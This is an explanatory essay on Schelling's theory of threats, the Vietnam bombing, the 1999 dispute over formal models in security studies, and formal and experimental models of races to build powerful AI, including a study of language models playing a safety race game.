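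The next pause lasted 37 days, until 31 January 1966, and was no easier to interpret. McNamara had recommended it both to give Hanoi a last chance to save face and to prepare the American public for further escalation. According to the Pentagon Papers, McNaughton wanted the bombing to resume unless the North met a list of conditions that included stopping Viet Cong attacks. North Vietnamese leaders would have had good evidence for seeing the pause either as a peace offer or as preparation for a bigger war.

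### In Schelling's defence

The officials applied the theory loosely. Schelling's ideal threat committed its maker, who could not call it off. The plan for Rolling Thunder instead kept the option at any point "to proceed or not, to escalate or not", and Johnson approved targets week by week. Schelling had reportedly advised a few weeks of bombing, but it lasted three years and eight months. Critics of the theory have to concede that nobody tried it in its ideal form, though a president who faces elections and a nervous public may never be able to.

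The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the bombing escalated too slowly and that a sudden, heavy attack would have worked. Ellsberg saw no sign that it would have. If he was right about how much the South mattered to Hanoi, Hanoi would also have refused to yield to a faster campaign.

Schelling's personal doubts are a weaker defence. The doubts Kaplan reports were private, and in print Schelling praised the Tonkin raid in 1966, when Rolling Thunder was already under way. Sent adds that he testified for the administration in the Senate in 1968, on the use of rational policy tools in the Defense Department. He broke with the government publicly on 8 May 1970, after American troops had entered Cambodia, when he led a group of Harvard professors who told Kissinger at the White House that he could no longer count on their advice. The Observer Research Foundation's *Thomas Schelling and the golden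 age of American strategy* (2016) suggests that objections to the operation, the mood on campus and a wish to escape a quagmire may all have played a part. By the time of the protest, Nixon was president and Rolling Thunder had been over for eighteen months. The protest shows that Schelling opposed the invasion, but it is weak evidence of what he had come to think of bombing as a form of bargaining.

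### Whether a formal model would have helped

Ellsberg presented a formal model of threats in a 1959 lecture. Its central quantity is the critical risk, which is how sure the threatened side must be that the threat is real before it gives way.

Suppose that fighting on is worth 100 to Hanoi if the United States keeps the bombing limited, and 0 if it carries out its worst threats. If the chance that it carries them out is *p*, fighting on is worth 100(1 − *p*). If giving up the South is worth 70, North Vietnam should yield once *p* passes 30 per cent, its critical risk. If it is worth only 10, the critical risk is 90 per cent. If giving up the South is worse than the worst bombing, no threat is enough. Ellsberg judged that North Vietnam's critical risk looked much higher than the Soviet Union's had over Cuba, and the risk it perceived much lower. He thought the United States could do very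 little to change either.

Ellsberg's model was six years old by the spring of 1965, and he worked in the Pentagon. The model shows that predicting Hanoi's response to the bombing required knowing its critical risk, but it cannot supply that value. On 18 February 1965, American intelligence agencies estimated that sustained attacks would probably make the North seek a respite rather than intensify the war. Anyone who had calibrated the model to that estimate would have given Hanoi a low critical risk and concluded that the bombing should work. By 22 April, the agencies thought the North would hold to its goal of military victory unless the United States greatly increased the bombing or sent in combat troops.

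Some people correctly predicted without equations that the bombing would fail. In *Reason Divorced from Reality*, Lebow (2006) recalls that Janice Gross Stein argued in a cafeteria in 1965, after Schelling's first lecture on *Arms and Influence*, that it would not humble Hanoi. This is one remembered conversation, but it fits Lebow's point that people understand signals only through their history, culture and past dealings with each other. Knowledge of Vietnam would probably have helped more than a better method in predicting how Hanoi would respond.

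A formal model would still have had the advantage that its users must enter a value for the other side's resolve to get an answer, and anyone who tried 10 instead of 70 would have seen the conclusion change. Schelling wrote that a coercer needs to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him", but a reader can accept the rest of his argument without having that knowledge. According to Ellsberg, one reason the plan to squeeze and talk won support in late 1964 from advisers who disagreed with one another was that it did not specify what the talks would be about.

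## How theorists formalised Schelling, and the dispute of 1999

The German economist Reinhard Selten was one of several mathematically minded readers who turned Schelling's examples into theory. In 1965 he published a formal test of whether the side making a threat would still want to carry it out when the time came. By the 1990s political scientists were publishing many models of this kind, and in 1999 a critic asked what the field had learned from them.

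### What Schelling's examples exposed

In the 1950s most game theorists studied games in which players can make binding agreements. Their standard model recorded only how much each group of players could secure by working together. Myerson points out that none of the examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* uses this model, because it leaves out who moves first, who knows what, and who can limit their own options. A payoff table records more detail, but it still treats the players as choosing once and at the same time.

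Myerson traced the link between Schelling and later theory through a few small remarks by John Harsanyi and Selten. In 1961 Harsanyi answered Schelling's criticism in a footnote, promising to extend his own theory of bargaining to games without binding agreements. In 1964 Selten ended a paper on cooperative games by noting that Schelling had asked how people commit themselves to threats and promises, a question that cooperative theory assumed away. In their 1988 book, the two credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments. Myerson had reason to be generous, since he was writing for a conference in Schelling's honour, but the first two remarks date from the 1960s and make much the same point.

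Harsanyi modelled games in which players do not know each other's payoffs, a difficulty that theorists had regarded as insurmountable, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*. He let each player be one of several types, such as a peaceful or an aggressive government. Everybody knows how likely each type is, but only the player knows its own type. Each player then chooses its best reply to the mixture of opponents it might be facing. Modelling Schelling's householder and burglar requires this approach, because each is unsure whether the other means to shoot.

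Harsanyi and Selten also looked for a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, without landmarks or custom. Schelling had already objected in 1960 that any theorist can believe his own rule is self-enforcing, because it would be if everybody accepted it. Myerson adds that players who followed such a rule would be treating its inventors as a kind of political authority. The experiments with buildings and city names support Schelling, because changing the labels changed people's choices while the payoffs stayed the same. Theorists had found ways to formalise commitment and uncertainty, but had no comparable success with the focal point.

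### A threat worth carrying out

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates commitment with two countries, A and B, that dispute a territory. Each gets a payoff of 2 if neither sends troops. If B sends troops and A gives way, B gets 3 and A gets 1. If both send troops, war is likely and each gets 0. A announces that it will send troops if B does.

If B believes this, it stays out, because 2 is better than 0. A gets 2 and never has to act on its announcement. This is one equilibrium, but in another B sends troops and A gives way.

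Selten's test starts at the end of the game. Once B's troops are in the territory, A gets 0 by fighting and 1 by giving way, so it would give way. B can work this out in advance, so A's threat fails. Selten accepted an equilibrium only if the players' plans would still be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach. Theorists call such an equilibrium subgame perfect, and Zagare used the same requirement in his reply to Field. In this game, only the equilibrium in which A gives way meets it.

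A can make the threat credible by changing its own payoffs, as the house buyer did with his bet. If A's government makes a public promise, and breaking it would lower its payoff by 2, then giving way is worth −1 and fighting is worth 0, so it would fight. A threat that only risks war can also work. If A commits itself to a course that leads to war with probability *q*, B can expect 3(1 − *q*) from sending troops, which is less than 2 whenever *q* is above one third.

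Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Theorists can use Harsanyi's types to work out when it is better than a firm threat. Suppose that B may be a country that will send troops whatever A says. The table shows what A can expect if it makes no threat, if it commits itself to certain war should B send troops, and if it commits itself to a risk of war just above one third.

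| Chance that B cannot be deterred | No threat | Certain war | One-third risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.87 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.93 |

If there is a 60 per cent chance that the opponent will not yield, a firm threat leaves A worse off than making no threat, because A would probably have to fight, but the risky threat still helps. At 80 per cent, A should make no threat at all. On Ellsberg's reading, Hanoi in 1965 was very probably the kind of opponent that would not yield.

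Schelling had the main ideas before these formal tools existed. Selten and Harsanyi added a procedure that others could apply to new cases, and economists soon did. In the late 1970s Spence and Avinash Dixit showed that a firm can profit by building an expensive plant with low running costs, because its rivals then expect it to produce a lot, and so compete less aggressively.

Formal work also showed the limits of an idea Schelling proposed in 1956. He suggested that rivals who cannot trust each other with one large concession might divide it into many small ones, so that each side always has something to lose by cheating. The Academy reports that theorists took more than forty years to develop this argument fully. Lockwood and Thomas showed in 2002 that two players who take turns often contribute substantially more than players who have only one round. Other researchers found that players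 reach the best possible level of contributions only under strong additional assumptions. The Academy thinks this may help explain why disarmament is so gradual.

### The disarmament agency's mathematicians

In the mid-1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid a group of mathematicians to study gradual disarmament. It hired them through Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm whose principals included Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author. Harsanyi and Aumann were among the consultants. Aumann told Hart (2005), in *An Interview with Robert Aumann*, that he had come to game theory through the problem of protecting a city from a squadron in which a few aircraft carried nuclear weapons and the rest were decoys.

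Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns did the work between 1965 and 1968 and produced five papers, according to the bookseller Blackwell's. In their model, players do not fully know what game they are in and have to learn from each other's moves.

A small example shows the difficulty. A country wants to smuggle banned parts to a hidden factory. Only one of two roads leads there, and foreign inspectors don't know which. Every month the country sends a lorry down one road while the inspectors watch one. A delivery succeeds if the lorry takes the right road and the inspectors are watching the other. Afterwards the inspectors learn which road the lorry took, but not whether it delivered anything.

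If the country uses the right road in the first month, it has a 50 per cent chance of success, but the inspectors then know which road to watch and it never succeeds again. If it ignores what it knows and tosses a coin every month, its chance is 25 per cent each month, but the inspectors learn nothing. Over twenty months it can expect half a delivery the first way and five the second. Schelling had stressed that a move in a conflict is also a message, and Aumann and Maschler could calculate how much of a secret a player should give away.

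Kreps and Petrosyan think Aumann's greatest contribution was to repeated games, and they say the theory of repeated games with incomplete information began with the agency's project. The project's legacy is therefore in mathematics, and any influence it had on the agency's negotiators is hard to trace.

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Schelling wrote with the political scientist Morton Halperin, probably came closer to actual arms negotiations. They argued in prose that arms control includes any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. By this standard, a treaty can succeed without reducing the number of weapons, and some useful restraint needs no treaty. Halperin worked on arms control in the Pentagon from 1966 and joined Kissinger's White House staff in 1969.

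The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences fits this way of thinking, because a country that can protect its cities has less to fear from starting a war. Aumann told Hart that around 1960 game theorists had objected to nuclear fallout shelters for the same reason. He thought it took a little game-theoretic thinking to see why a shelter can look aggressive, but he explained it in a few sentences without algebra.

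A career and the treaty's resemblance to the book do not prove that the book influenced the treaty, since officials could have reached the same conclusion independently. But the prose was easier to use than the theorems, because an official can ask of any weapon whether it makes striking first more tempting. To apply the theorems, a negotiator would have needed a list of the games the other side might be playing, with a probability for each.

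At the end of the 1980s, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied formal modelling to Schelling's own subject. They found that the stability of an arms agreement can depend on how much the parties know.

### Walt's complaint

Models like theirs had become common enough to worry some of their colleagues. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, Stephen Walt (1999), a specialist in international security, credited Downs and Rocke with that result but doubted that the modellers had many like it. He judged theories by their precision and consistency, their originality, and their empirical support, and he valued the last two most. He placed Schelling in a first wave of theorists who used simple models as illustrations, and thought the second wave had produced harder mathematics without a corresponding gain in insight.

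Many of the results Walt examined seemed trivial to him. James Morrow's elaborate 1989 model of crises implied, among other things, that states do not start a crisis when they think the other side has a big advantage. Walt also thought that Frank Zagare and D. Marc Kilgour's model of deterrence reinvented the theory without improving it.

Walt also accused modellers of giving old ideas new names, citing James Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war as an example. War is costly, so Fearon asked why rivals do not agree in advance on the terms that the fighting would produce. He answered that leaders have reasons to misrepresent their strength and resolve, and that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Walt replied that earlier writers had described both secrecy between states and the lack of a world government to enforce promises.

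Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow made the stronger case in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*. They pointed out that the lack of a world government does not by itself explain war, because rivals can often reach a settlement without one. Resolve also differs from other secrets. A government can prove it has a hidden missile by showing it to inspectors, but it cannot prove its resolve by declaring it, because a bluffer would say the same. Walt acknowledged this difference in a footnote. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, later pointed out that he and a co-author had cited Fearon's article approvingly.

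In *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, Powell defended Fearon's work on costly signals, which are actions that only a determined state would be likely to take. Walt had called the idea virtually identical to a distinction Jervis drew in 1970, but Fearon derived a prediction from it that Powell could not find in Jervis. A visible alliance should prevent many challenges, but if a crisis occurs anyway, deterrence should fail more often, because only a determined challenger would ignore the alliance. Powell reported that this prediction fitted the data better than explanations based on the balance of power or of interests.

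Walt's complaint about trivial results is harder to dismiss. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow answered that modellers who try to derive familiar conclusions also learn which ones do not follow. That is a good reason to check an old argument formally, but it does not make every successful check worth an article.

### Whether anyone tested the models

Walt counted the articles containing a formal model that four journals published between 1989 and 1998, and recorded how many offered systematic evidence.

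| Journal | Formal articles | With systematic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *World Politics* | 12 | 5 |
| *Journal of Conflict Resolution* | 37 | 13 |
| *International Studies Quarterly* | 26 | 10 |
| *International Organization* | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 35 |

Walt concluded from the 39 per cent figure that testing was not central to formal work, while Powell concluded the opposite. Neither made a comparable count for verbal theories, so the figure cannot show which approach is worse. Powell did observe that two of the most influential verbal works, Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* and Jervis's article on cooperation between wary states, contain no systematic tests either. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow added that one researcher can propose a theory and another test it. Two researchers had already tested Fearon's argument that democratic leaders are less likely to back down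 in a crisis.

Niou and Ordeshook (1999) conceded more in *Return of the Luddites*. They agreed that formal work on security seldom starts from a well-documented regularity, and that researchers rarely test rival models of deterrence or bargaining against each other. This is the strongest evidence for Walt's side, because a model can fit the data and still do no better than its competitors, as Richardson's did when he fitted it to military spending before 1914.

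Walt also found some of the existing tests weaker than they looked. In *War and Reason* (1992), Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman argued that democracies may attack first because dictatorships expect them to be reluctant to fight. One of their cases was Cyprus, where democratic Turkey used force in 1974 but not in 1967. Greece was under military rule both times, so the type of government could not explain the difference. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman wrote that the Greek dictatorship had faced constraints "more typical of a democracy". Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow replied that the cases only illustrated the logic and that the evidence was statistical. They said the theory did modestly at worst and well at best in another researcher's corrected test. If so, the theory has some statistical support, but the Cyprus case does not add to it.

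### Errors that prose can hide

Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow put consistency before Walt's other criteria. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so no evidence can count against a theory that contains one. Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, called formal models the strongest possible protection against bad argument and criticised Walt for seeming to accept inconsistency. Walt had said that Keynes's *General Theory* was a watershed despite its gaps and inconsistencies. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow thought many of Walt's examples were vague or incomplete rather than contradictory, and agreed that nobody should abandon a theory merely because it contains an error.

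Their best example was Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Powell examined the argument formally in 1989 and found that it holds only if neither country can end the crisis by giving up what they are quarrelling over, an assumption Schelling had not stated. If either can, nuclear war can occur in the model only by accident. Even a frightened government does better to concede than to strike first if a successful first strike would still bring terrible retaliation.

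Strategists had repeated Schelling's argument for almost thirty years without noticing this. The result is limited because it assumes that the other side will accept a surrender. It also doesn't rule out the danger in Schelling's first model, where each side has some chance of attacking for no good reason. But it gives a government in a crisis something specific to check, which is whether its opponent has a tolerable way to back down.

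A second example from Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow is less convincing. They noted that Waltz describes states as facing a prisoner's dilemma, but elsewhere says that politics among the European great powers tended towards a game of pure conflict. Players can cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not in a two-player game of pure conflict. A defender of Waltz could answer that the second remark concerns only some states. Walt had already found another contradiction in the same book without using algebra, since Waltz says both that the superpowers compete everywhere and that outlying regions hardly matter to them.

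In one of Powell's models, states cooperate if fighting costs enough. Walt had called this cost essentially identical to the balance between offence and defence, an older idea about whether it is better to attack or to defend. Powell used an example to show that the two differ. Suppose that victory is worth 1, fighting costs *c*, and a state wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks and 0.4 if the other side attacks. Attacking is worth 0.6 − *c* and being attacked is worth 0.4 − *c*. The advantage of attacking is 0.2 whatever *c* is, so the cost of war can rise greatly without changing the balance. Powell allowed that Walt might have had another definition in mind, but said that Walt had not stated one clearly enough to tell.

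In 1997 Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and a colleague announced a surprising equilibrium in the *American Political Science Review* that turned out to result from a mathematical error. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow cited this in their own favour, because explicit assumptions had allowed someone to find the mistake and left nothing to debate. But the article had already passed the journal's referees, which fits Walt's argument that difficult mathematics reduces the number of people able to criticise a theory.

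Walt was also right that a consistent model may not yield a prediction. Many of the newer models had several equilibria, and theorists narrowed them down with stricter definitions of rational behaviour, including some derived from Selten's test. Walt cited a 1991 model of reputation by Barry Nalebuff in which every state intervenes in a minor conflict in one equilibrium and no state does in another. Which equilibrium counts as rational depends on the analyst's preferred definition. None of the replies defending logical rigour solves this problem.

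### Use outside the universities

Walt feared that formal theory might come to dominate security studies and cut the field off from real problems. Lisa Martin (1999), in *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, examined the methods used in articles that six leading journals published between 1994 and 1998, and judged the fear of dominance unfounded. Martin, who described herself as a consumer rather than a producer of formal theory, also thought Walt had put rational choice on trial while claiming to defend variety.

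Some modellers were less interested in variety. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A New Science of Politics?*, Niou and Ordeshook wrote that informal discussion may be enlightening but "remains mere journalism" until formal theorists give it a scientific grounding. By that standard, *The Strategy of Conflict* was largely journalism when Harsanyi and Selten took their problems from it. Powell was more modest, and wrote that his article and Walt's both exemplified "the worst in research design". Walt had compared the approaches without systematic comparative evidence, and Powell admitted choosing cases to counter Walt's points.

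Walt complained that modellers had been largely absent from the main security debates of the 1990s. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow answered by citing a computer model that Bueno de Mesquita had developed to forecast political decisions. Stanley Feder of the CIA reported that the model was accurate about 90 per cent of the time, and that it was right whenever its forecasts contradicted those of the intelligence community.

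The 90 per cent figure means little without knowing how hard the questions were, but the record of disagreements is a real comparison. It is also better evidence of official use than anyone has for the agency's theorems. The analysts supplied the model's inputs, so its better conclusions came from applying equations to what people who knew the countries already believed.

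## The first AI race model and its successors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a formal model of how much safety competing teams would give up to be the first to build a very powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published it that October, when this rivalry had barely begun. The journal *AI & Society* published the article in 2016, and later modellers have often started from it.

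### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The other teams' safety levels do not affect this chance.

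A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so skill decides most races when *µ* is 10. When *µ* is 0.5, a reckless team can beat any careful one.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success.

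They solved the game for three settings. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's.

### How much safety a lead can buy

The setting in which everyone knows everything is the easiest to solve by hand. Suppose there are two teams and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with probability *s* − Δ, so winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting is therefore worth it when

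*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can set its safety to at most Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is enmity, or to 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, its maximum safety is 0.5. The rival would get 0.3 by reducing its own safety enough to win, and the same by staying behind (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to reduce its safety. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's maximum safety is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

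Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive it as a limiting case of a more general model and also give the rival's safety as 1 − *e* times the leader's. In the example with enmity of 0.4, the rival's safety is 0.3, just low enough to draw level with the leader. The rival still loses, and it makes the race dangerous only because of what it would do if the leader were more careful.

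### Why knowing more can be worse

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability *x*, each of two teams chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams take more risk.

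The table applies the formulas to two teams and shows the overall chance of disaster.

| Range of capability (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | All capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, two bitter enemies who know neither team's capability are perfectly safe, because a team that cut corners would give up safety for a small improvement in odds of winning that it can't see. Once they can see each other's capability, the leader has to give up some safety whenever its lead is less than 1, which happens in three out of four races.

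Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more the teams know, but they acknowledge in the text that this is too strong. In the bottom row, where enmity is low and corner-cutting matters more than skill, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability. In all four rows, teams that know nothing are safest.

In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought real AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. Companies now trade places on public leaderboards every month. If the model is right that such information increases risk, this change has made the race more dangerous.

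Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With *µ* = 2 and full enmity, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 per cent. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At *µ* = 10 the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not the Bueno de Mesquita who answered Walt), Dziuda and Polborn, also finds that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk. In that model the firms share a fixed pool of resources, and more of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms. Because the two models have different premises, the conclusion that more competitors usually raise the risk is better supported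 than the one about information.

### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. In their model of two competing states, the state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a score 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6, and almost always when *m* is 30.

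This changes the result about information. Two states that learn each other's capability may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut corners. When the race is decisive, the second effect is stronger. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety slightly adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay careful. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous when it is below.

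Deciding whether AI developers should reveal their progress requires knowing *m*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues concede is hard to quantify. They suggest that *m* rises as researchers become more certain how to build a technology, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans were working fast and in secret.

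They also fill a two-by-two table with historical cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap. Their example of private information and a large gap is Khrushchev's boasting about missile production, when the Americans wrongly believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. They chose only one case per cell and already knew how each had ended, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

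Every setting becomes more dangerous if the loser also runs risky tests. The loser's safety then counts too, so each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. When neither state knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each state chooses 55 per cent of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner's precautions counted, unless that was already the maximum.

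### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

People often assume that a terrible enough risk will make rivals slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't. Suppose that two players can each deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deploying it costs *I* and goes well with probability *π*. If it goes badly, each player loses *D*. Suppose also that whoever comes second gets no share of the benefits. Then

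deploying first is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and

letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. If *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *π* is one half and *D* is 100, the first player to deploy expects to lose 10 and the other expects to lose 50. Each player therefore prefers to go first, although both expect a loss.

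Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 20, where going first starts to beat going second, to 120, where deployment starts to pay for itself. If *D* is 1,000 instead, it runs from 20 to 1,020. So a worse catastrophe leaves the decision to race unchanged and makes it irrational over a wider range. (The published proof that the region widens has a sign error, but the conclusion is correct.)

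The result depends on what happens if a player waits. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, the best outcome in the example. Tan leaves out this outcome because the model concerns a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back survives. In the standoff, *D* does not cancel out, and the example's threshold for attacking is 120 and rises with *D*.

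Tan also considers the case where each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI would go well with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.4. With *D* at 100, this adds 20 to the value of going first, so the player would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to go first. Sharing the benefits weakens this incentive. In the original example, neither player wants to go first if the second is guaranteed more than 40 per cent of the benefits.

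Roussel and colleagues model states that choose between a pause and a race. They also assume that a catastrophe hits both sides, but they find that a worse catastrophe makes a pause easier. Armstrong and colleagues had fixed the payoff from a disaster at 0, the same as losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues instead set the loss from a catastrophe at *C*, which can be greater than 1, the value of a safe win.

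The next table gives one state's payoffs from their equations. It assumes that the rivals are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, racing carries a 15 per cent risk, and a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning (a "decisiveness" of 10, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' term).

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
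| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 3, each state does best to copy the other, as in Myerson's game of friendliness and aggression. Pausing is then better if the chance that the rival will pause is above 48 per cent. The game changes from the first type to the second at a *C* of about 1.6. Above about 8.9, a state should pause even if it knows its rival will race.

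A gap between the rivals produces another outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If *C* stays at 3 and one state has a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

These thresholds are sensitive to the assumed risk. If the risk is 8 per cent instead of 15, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium only when *C* is above 2.4. If it is 25 per cent, the threshold is about 0.8. In the equations, the assumed risk also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, although in practice a dangerous shortcut might save little time.

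The word "moratorium" is also too strong, because in the equations a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. The payoff of 0.50 when both pause is each state's even chance of winning. The model therefore better describes two states that both develop AI very carefully than two that have stopped. Roussel and colleagues think governments may be nearing the threshold, citing open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes, but none of these is a measure of *C*.

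Roussel and colleagues therefore disagree with Tan about whether holding back can prevent the catastrophe. They assume that a rival may hold back too, while Tan assumes that it will deploy anyway. The comparison shows that the answer depends on what the rival would do, but algebra cannot settle which assumption is true of the United States and China.

### Warnings that rivals don't believe

In all these models, players already know how dangerous the technology is. The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* instead models two competing AI labs that have to find out. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab.

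The results depend on the assumption that a lab gains if its rival slows down. A lab that hears a warning from its rival therefore has reason to suspect exaggeration, and even strong evidence may not lead the two to act together. The labs can also get stuck in a "hysteresis trap", in which each is so afraid of losing its place that it sets the level of risk at which it will act too high ever to act. A lab that shares only its most alarming evidence makes this worse, because the other lab learns to discount whatever it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence for itself.

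Fearon described this problem for states that want to prove their resolve, and here it applies to proving that a danger exists. The problem also gives a reason for sharing information. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this reason because its teams never need to convince one another that the risk exists.

### Playing the race with people

None of this shows how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also had the higher immediate payoff. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe paid 2.4 and Safe paid 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe paid 2 and Safe paid 0.6.

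From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and the two split the prize if they were level. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

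The next table shows a player's average earnings under these rules when the player and a rival each stick to one action.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Only the player Unsafe | Only the rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 60 per cent, such a player should choose Safe only if the rival has more than about a two-thirds chance of doing the same. At 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance is enough. This is only a rough guide because real players could switch between rounds, but people who calculated should have been much more careful in the 90 per cent group.

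Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that higher risk would lead to more Safe choices, but found no significant difference in Unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a standard choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either.

The title's claim comes from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was imitation. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first-round choice. For players who had just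 chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being further ahead was the reverse.

### Playing the race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to races with up to five players. They first tested the models' understanding with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the expected payoffs. Models that could recite the rules often failed to keep track of the race or calculate the expected payoff of a choice. Giving the models the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two actions could change how they later played, although the game was the same.

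The models used different strategies, and some with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded quite differently to risk, their rival's last move and their own position. Adding a third, fourth or fifth player did not consistently raise or lower Unsafe play. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

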